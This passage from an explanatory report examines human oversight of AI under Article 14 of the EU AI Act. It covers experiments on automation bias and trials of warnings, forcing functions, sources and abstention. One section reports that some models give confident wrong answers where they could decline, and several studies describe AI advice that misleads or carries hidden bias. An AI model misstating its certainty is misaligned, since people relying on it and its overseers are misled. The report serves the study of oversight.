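The defence explains why people accepted so many wrong answers, but it does not show that they could tell which answers were wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people without payment or feedback rejected 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clear in their first experiment, at 20% and 7%, so people could detect some errors. Still, they missed most of them, even though the problems take only seconds to check. For example, if a ball costs ten cents and a bat costs a dollar more, the two cost $1.20 together, not the $1.10 given in the problem.

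The film questions are weaker evidence of poor checking, because people cannot work out a detail like the colour of a turtle by reasoning, but they are better evidence about confidence. People who could not check an answer had only the AI's reliability as a reason to believe it, yet many moved from doubt to near certainty. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people could check, they were still about as confident with wrong advice as with right advice. In both cases, confidence depended much more on whether people had an answer from the AI than on whether it was true.

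Better chatbots will make fewer errors, but nothing in these experiments suggests that people will get better at spotting the remaining errors. This matters a great deal for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors, though it matters little for someone who would have got fewer than half of the answers right without the chatbot.

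## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and the value of a human overseer

In the chatbot experiments, people missed most of the errors researchers had planted. Yet Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will soon require organisations to have people watch for errors in AI systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems used in areas such as recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and others are parts of products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

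The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the text calls automation bias
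- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output.

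The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are probably the areas where a wrong match does the most harm.

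A second reviewer may add little, since pairs in Skitka's flight simulator study did no better than people working alone. Requiring reviewers to work "separately" should discourage them from leaving the work to each other, but two people who see the same blurred photograph and suggested match may still make the same mistake.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European Commission cited delays in appointing national authorities and a lack of technical standards when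 it proposed the amendment.

The standards will set out how providers can comply. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for hiring software, which includes whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can change a ranking in ordinary cases as well as exceptional ones.

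### What the law can demand of a mental tendency

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias and does not mention algorithm aversion. It also requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, so a provider might think that a warning in the manual is enough. Such a warning would probably achieve little, because the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire alert already knew that the alert alone was not enough evidence.

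Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading, in which providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But Article 14 places the duty on the provider, while the deployer controls many of the bias's causes, such as workload and tiredness. They therefore read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes they control.

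Proving a violation would be difficult under either reading. A wrong decision alone rarely shows that automation bias was the cause, and repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including records of how long each decision took. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover human oversight requirements.

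People may also disagree about which decisions were wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider says that its hiring software is fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the test, even though four to three is the most even split possible with seven interviews. An overseer who let the result stand might have been deferring to the software, or might have seen this problem with the provider's test.

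Which legal requirements are useful also depends on what the overseer did wrong. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, which they compare to negligence, someone follows the machine without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has looked at the evidence and still follows the machine because they trust it too much.

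Jovchevski and colleagues take one of their examples of the strong form from an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the expert adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved 29 estimates and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, but they are judging the experts by results the experts could not have known, since even someone with good reason to trust the AI will sometimes abandon a right answer.

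Their invented example of a loan officer is more convincing. The officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system learned from data with too few gig workers, but defers to it because it is usually right. Low confidence does not excuse deferring here, because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

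A regulator can address the weak form by requiring deployers to record whether overseers opened the evidence. These records would not reveal the strong form, because it can occur even when the overseer opens everything, as the loan officer did. Detecting the strong form requires comparing people's judgements before and after they see the AI's output, preferably on cases with known answers.

Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from their definition of automation bias. By that definition, a company that gave its reviewers ten seconds per case could have worthless oversight without any automation bias, and a rule aimed only at the bias would miss the problem.

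### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and found that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by letting officials promise that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person rather than on the agency that chose the system or the company that sold it.

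Green doubts that better training or explanations would solve this. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". He would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review its case before the agency could adopt the system.

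The AI Act combines human oversight with other requirements for high-risk systems, such as documentation and record-keeping, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those are met. This makes the Act less comparable to policies that offer a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Green's worry still applies, though, since a provider can declare a remaining risk acceptable because a person will oversee the system.

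Another reply is that oversight has benefits. Corrêa's *Better together* reviews the arguments that it can reduce bias and error and that it makes a person accountable for the result. The second flaw Green identifies also depends on what would have happened without the oversight rule. The rule did harm by making the algorithm acceptable if the agency would otherwise have abandoned it, but even a weak overseer may have been an improvement if the agency would have used it anyway with nobody watching. A survey of policies cannot show which case is more common.

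His proposal is compatible with Article 14. If oversight has to be effective, regulators could demand evidence that it works before a system goes into use. Whether providers could supply that evidence depends on how well people correct AI output.

### Overseers and unfair recommendations

Researchers at the European Commission tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or loan each time. Some worked alone, some saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might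 lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who worked without AI favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

But the professionals did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than people without AI, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it. They relied on the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy, but enough to pick up some of its bias.

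Participants also had little reason to resist the bias, because Gaudeul and colleagues paid them for how well the chosen applicants performed, not for being fair. Data on gender and nationality raised the hiring model's accuracy from 85% to 91%, although the researchers did not check this on separate data. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. An overseer who works for the deployer may also put the company's interests first.

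The influence was much stronger in an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). Its 528 participants had four minutes per job to choose three of five CVs to put forward for interview. The main candidates were about equally qualified, and their names and memberships indicated their race. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time.

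The advice behind that figure was not obviously bad. The candidates were equally good, so a biased recommendation looked as reasonable as a fair one, and each participant saw a biased AI for only two jobs, too few to reveal a pattern. Real recruiters could have the same difficulty if they see only their own cases, which is a reason to have someone examine the results of many decisions together.

There is also evidence that recruiters can make an AI's shortlists fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored how equally recruiting treated women and men, with higher scores meaning fairer results. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. After recruiters looked through them and picked candidates, the score was 0.791, close to the 0.813 for recruiters who searched without the recommendations. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched scored higher still. Unlike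 the participants in the other two experiments, these recruiters could look for candidates beyond those they were shown.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on accuracy. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an overseer would.

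| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (within chance) |

One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes on that task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

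*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of person or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments had not tested the AI alone. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

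Combinations of people and AI did better when each did a different part of the task, although other features of those experiments may explain this. People can also contribute without making the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may start to make the same mistakes as the AI and lose some of that advantage.

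These averages show that overseers often lower accuracy when the AI is better than they are. But every mistake counts equally in the averages, and an overseer may be there to prevent one especially harmful kind.

### When an override helps

For yes-or-no decisions, it is possible to calculate how good an overseer has to be. Suppose the machine is right with probability a. The overseer overrides a share h of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. Overriding a right output costs 1, and letting a wrong one stand costs k. The average cost per output is then

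without an overseer: k(1 − a)

with an overseer: k(1 − a)(1 − h) + af

The overseer saves k(1 − a)h by catching errors and adds af by overriding right answers. Oversight therefore helps only if

h / f > a / (k(1 − a))

The table shows how many times as likely the overseer must be to override a wrong output as a right one:

| Machine is right | Errors equally costly (k = 1) | Missed error ten times as costly (k = 10) |
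|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99.9 |

A figure below 1 means the machine is too unreliable for such a high-stakes decision, because reversing all its outputs would be better than accepting them all. The person in the earlier 100 cases had a ratio of 2, below the 4 they needed when all errors were equally harmful.

In Shaw and Nave's reasoning problems, participants who received payment and feedback were 5.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer from the chatbot as a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, overseers with that ratio help only when the machine is right less than about 84% of the time. If it is ten times as harmful, they help when the machine is right less than about 98% of the time. Participants without payment or feedback had a ratio of only 1.6, which lowers the two limits to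 about 62% and 94%. All four limits are somewhat too high, because people who rejected a wrong answer did not always find the right one.

An organisation may not know h, because nobody has a list of the errors that everyone missed. But the condition can also be written in terms of the overrides alone. Oversight helps if the share of overrides that replace a wrong output is greater than

1 / (1 + k)

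With k = 1, half of the overrides must be right to break even, but with k = 10, only one in 11 must be. The organisation therefore has to find out the right answer only for the overridden cases. Even that can be hard in hiring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews, with later job performance as one of the outcomes. An employer can see how an applicant performs after an overseer reverses the system's rejection, but can't see how an applicant would have performed if the overseer hadn't reversed the system's acceptance.

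The choice of k is also a political question. A lender may think that a bad loan is much worse than a wrongly refused one, while an applicant may think the opposite. Article 14 exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so k should include the harm to the people affected as well as the deployer's costs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only automation bias, the law may accept some unnecessary overrides to keep humans in control of decisions. They warn that these overrides can also violate people's rights.

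### What changes as machines improve

Suppose an overseer overrides 40% of a machine's wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones, a ratio of 20, and all errors are equally serious. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the overseer catches 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and introduces 19. If it is right 99% of the time, the same overseer catches four and introduces about 20. The ratio an overseer needs to catch as many errors as they introduce roughly doubles each time the machine's error rate halves.

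The overseer may also monitor the machine less well as it improves, since people in the simulator studies monitored reliable systems less well. Paragraph 4(b) of Article 14 names automation bias, although *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for not acknowledging this decline in monitoring.

Overseers can still improve on a very accurate machine if they override it rarely and only on strong evidence. Suppose a machine gets 99% of 10,000 outputs right. An overseer who corrects ten of the 100 errors and overrides five right outputs reduces the total to 95 errors. Organisations can also send people only the doubtful cases. If the machine is right on 70% of those and all errors are equally serious, overseers need to be more than about 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, however accurate the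 machine is on the rest.

Liu and colleagues tested whether people can help an AI with cases unlike those it was trained on. On three difficult tasks, people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone (see *Confirmation bias*). An overseer who is meant to catch unusual failures therefore needs to be tested on unusual cases.

### Reasons for oversight that do not depend on accuracy

Some reasons for having a human overseer would remain even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any person. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people affected by life-and-death decisions are owed a human moral judgement. In their view, an overseer must be able to justify the decision by the facts of the case, and saying that the system is usually right is not enough. They also suggest that a mistake made by deferring to a machine is morally worse than the same mistake made by a machine acting alone,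 because the human was there to exercise judgement.

This is a good argument against rubber-stamping, but it does not settle how much accuracy to give up. A patient might reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a more thoughtful one. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it is much better than people at something they cannot verify. The argument is stronger when a decision involves values as well as facts, as in judging whether a military target is worth the risk to civilians.

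Accountability is another reason to have a human overseer. Somebody must be able to explain a decision, hear a complaint and correct a mistake, and a machine cannot be punished or sued. But Green's objection applies here too, because an organisation can use the overseer to absorb the blame. It is fair to hold the overseer responsible for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to change it. The organisation should still be responsible for choosing the system and setting the workload.

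Accountability can also make people defer more. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools because the tools reduced the professional risk of their decisions, even though many of them did not consider the tools particularly reliable. US doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, may be flagged as overprescribers. Overseers will learn not to override a system if their employers investigate only the overrides that go wrong.

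The power to stop a system is valuable even if the overseer judges individual cases no better than the machine. Suppose a lender's system normally refuses 20% of applicants, and a faulty update raises this to 60% overnight. Each refusal may look plausible to the person reviewing it, but anyone watching the daily refusal rate would see that something had changed. Whoever watches the rate needs the authority to halt the system, and the lender needs another way to process applications while it is off.

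## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

A human overseer improves on an accurate machine only if they override its wrong outputs much more often than its right ones. A measure against over-reliance should therefore help people tell good advice from bad, not just make them more suspicious of all advice.

A simple way to measure how well people tell right AI advice from wrong is to subtract the share of wrong advice they accept from the share of right advice they accept. Someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a gap of 20 points. If a warning lowers both figures by 15 points, they rely on the AI less but are no better at telling the two apart, and the gap is still 20. If it lowers only their acceptance of wrong advice by 15 points, the gap grows to 35.

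### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces "cognitive forcing functions" in AI systems to these practices. These functions are meant to get people to form their own view before the AI's answer can replace it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known trial of the idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary versions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

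With forcing, people followed 48% of the wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, compared with 64% in the ordinary versions. They found the right ingredient for 27% of those meals instead of 8%, though people without any AI found it for 49%. Overall accuracy was practically the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people rejected right suggestions, but their other figures imply how often people were correct when the AI was right:

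ordinary versions: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

forcing versions: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

The gap grew from about 8 points to 19, so forcing helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The overall score hardly changed because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on the right suggestions cancelled most of the larger gain on the wrong ones. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the trial does not show which one to use.

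Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Explanations that gave only part of the reasoning reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing can help only if people would find the error by thinking for themselves, and predicting violence is probably much harder than identifying the rice on a plate.

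### Delaying or withholding advice

An AI system can also show its answer only when the user asks for it, or only when it differs from the user's own. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border guard checks a traveller against a passport. The AI was a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

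In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and could request it for the rest, which they did only 27% of the time. They followed the answer more often when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were undecided. Making people ask lowered their accuracy slightly when the AI was right, did not clearly improve it when the AI was wrong, and left overall accuracy about the same.

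In the last experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer beside the faces. For other pairs they answered first, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but makes people reject more right advice. Their figures for this experiment show nearly the reverse:

| When the AI's answer appeared | Ended up with its wrong answer | Rejected its right answer | Correct overall |
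|---|---|---|---|
| With the faces | 28% | 6.0% | 92.3% |
| Only after a disagreement | 38% | 4.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. People gave more wrong answers in the second arrangement because they had independently made the same mistake as the AI on about a quarter of the face pairs it got wrong, and nothing then prompted them to look again. Kokje and colleagues point out that the second arrangement does better on the AI's errors if these cases are left out, but this removes the hardest pairs from the second arrangement's results and not from the first's.

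People handled the disagreements they saw quite well. They kept their own answer 84% of the time when the AI was wrong and 41% of the time when it was right. About 54% of their overrides were correct, just above the 50% needed to do better than the AI if all mistakes count equally.

An organisation could also collect the human's and the AI's judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule, without showing anyone the AI's advice. Kokje and colleagues cite a study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one facial examiner's judgements with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. People can't over-rely on advice they never see, but someone would still have to check the combined judgements.

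### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is the cheapest measure. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several in an invented medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. An imaginary AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always on the same kind of sample, where the cells were split 60 to 40. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples:

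| Experiment | Participants | Warning | Errors with warning | Errors without warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | (same) | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 198 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| 3 | 243 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 35% |

The third experiment included a group that worked without the AI and misclassified only 4% of these samples. It also repeated the general warning from the second experiment, but the warning had no clear benefit while people were using the AI. Averaged over both experiments, the error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing the risk of error instead of the accuracy rate, but the difference between the 13% and the 20% in the first experiment could have been due to chance.

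The warnings made people hardly any more likely to reject correct advice. People misclassified only about 1% or 2% of the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, whether or not they had read a warning. This is probably because they could see the answer on the screen, so a warning only had to make them look. They may not have needed the information in the warning. In the first experiment, people who had received no warning estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed its errors more than anyone else.

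A warning is likely to help less when people can't spot an error just by looking at the output. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, and improved error detection in three kinds of task. Such a description gives people a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

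Bo and colleagues (2024) nevertheless got their best result from a general disclaimer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, about 400 people each answered two law-school logic questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. The disclaimer reminded people to verify the information. Another version highlighted words that the model had been unsure about, and a third argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which one it meant. The table counts only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

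| Version | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Highlighting mostly made people rely on the AI less. It cut acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, although the drop for right advice could have been due to chance. The disclaimer was the only version that made people significantly better at telling right advice from wrong, by Bo and colleagues' measure. This benefit may not last, because each participant saw the disclaimer only a few times, and people learn to ignore a message that appears on every answer. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve final scores. When the same people estimated quantities, such as the number of jellybeans in a picture, none of the versions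 made them better at telling right advice from wrong.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations are supposed to let people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Providing sources might therefore reduce over-reliance more than providing explanations.

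Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An LLM called Theta gave the right answer to half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last column estimates what people would score if Theta were right 90% of the time and they behaved in the same way:

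| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Score if Theta were 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | +3 | 74% |

The gap was negative for bare answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions on which the wrong answer seemed more plausible. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they improved discrimination. Explanations made people accept more of both. With an accurate model, however, explanations alone would give a higher score than sources alone, because most of the extra answers people accepted would be right. An organisation that mainly needs its staff to catch rare errors should still prefer sources.

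Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not open them, though those who opened one may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

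Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the difference may be because those questions were easier. No right answer had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers.

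Showing people more information doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. People who saw the richest display accepted 77% of the AI's right advice and 65% of its wrong advice, compared with 68% and 56% for the plainest display. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, but accuracy rose from about 62% to 67% because people had been relying on the AI too little. Expertise may not protect people from a persuasive explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors made fewer mistakes than lay people when a wrong AI suggestion was only a label (66% versus 76%), but not significantly fewer when the suggestion came with written reasoning.

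### Feedback on how people use AI

Feedback on how much people rely on AI is meant to make them notice when they have stopped thinking for themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people practised fractions with an assistant that gave complete solutions only on request. Between problems, some participants saw how much help they had been asking for and what this meant for their skills. The feedback lowered the odds of asking for a complete solution (odds ratio 0.47), which would reduce a 50% chance to 32%. It also raised the odds of a right answer on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51), which would increase a 50% chance to 60%. A scheme that gave ten points for a right answer with little or no help, but only one point if the person had asked for the complete solution, had no detectable effect.

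The experiment measured how much work people handed over, not whether they accepted wrong advice, so it provides no direct evidence about discrimination. It is relevant to oversight because people who are good at a task tend to be better at catching an AI's mistakes, and they may lose that skill if the AI does all the work. Feedback on the judgements themselves has had less consistent results. The tutorial tested by He and colleagues did not clearly improve decisions, and in the study by Jones and colleagues, learning the correct answers made participants more vulnerable to an adviser that had been right so far.

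### AI that declines to answer

If an AI system declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, there is less wrong advice to accept. Models differ widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, November 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, October 2026).

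Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so it answers about 12 of the remaining 20 questions wrongly and declines eight. The second has a guessing rate of 4%, so it gives about one wrong answer and declines 19. If users accept 80% of wrong answers, they end up with about nine errors from the first model and fewer than one from the second. By comparison, the most successful warning in Vicente and Matute's experiments reduced errors by only about half. But a model with a low guessing rate isn't necessarily useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%.

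Declining can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group's AI always gave advice. The other group's AI declined on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random, after telling people that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions:

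| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skill highest | 38% | 53% |
| The other 340 | 73% | 68% |

The fall in the second group could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that selective advice saves self-rated experts the effort of repeatedly weighing recommendations against their own judgement. Those experts did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about two of the 15 points.

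All the advice in this experiment was good, so nobody could over-rely on it. The results show that an AI that sometimes declines to give advice can make confident people more receptive, but they don't show whether those people would still reject bad advice. The AI also declined at random, whereas a real system should decline on the cases it finds hardest. Inexperienced users may need the most help with those cases, and an overseer would have to decide them alone.

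### Testing an overseer with known errors

The effects of these measures depend so much on the task that an organisation cannot assume a measure that worked in a trial will work for its own overseers. It can test them by planting errors. For example, a lender could take 950 of its system's recommendations that it has checked and found to be right, add 50 that it knows to be wrong, and pass all 1,000 to an overseer in the usual way. Before starting, the overseer predicts how they will do. An invented result might be:

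| | Overseer's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 950 | 10 | 38 |

The overseer expected to catch 80% of the errors but caught 40%. They also overrode 4% of the right outputs, so the gap between the two rates was 36 points instead of the 79 they had predicted. If all mistakes are equally serious, the lender would have done better without the overseer, with 50 mistakes instead of 68. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as harmful as overriding a right one, the overseer reduced the total harm from 500 units to 338.

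Repeating the test with sources or a forced pause would show whether the measure helps this overseer, and whether they catch more errors only because they override the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. However, 50 errors are too few to detect small improvements. The margin of error on a 40% catch rate is about 14 points either way, and comparing two such tests could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. That is larger than the 16-point effect of forcing in Buçinca and colleagues' trial.

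The test also probably makes the overseer look better at catching errors than they are. If the system normally makes five errors in 1,000 outputs, a test with 50 in 1,000 makes errors ten times as common. In simulators, people monitored unreliable machines more closely than reliable ones. Overseers who know about the test may also pay more attention while it lasts. Spreading the 50 errors over 10,000 outputs and several months would be more realistic, but the lender would have to remove each planted error before it affected an applicant.

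More seriously, the lender can plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of. An overseer could catch every misread income and still miss a new kind of fraud. The lender's checks may also have missed errors among the 950 supposedly right outputs, so it should re-examine any output the overseer overrides before counting the override as a mistake. Some failures, such as a slight preference for one group among equally good applicants, can't be seen in any single output. And an overseer who scores well might still not stop the whole system when necessary, or their manager might not let them.
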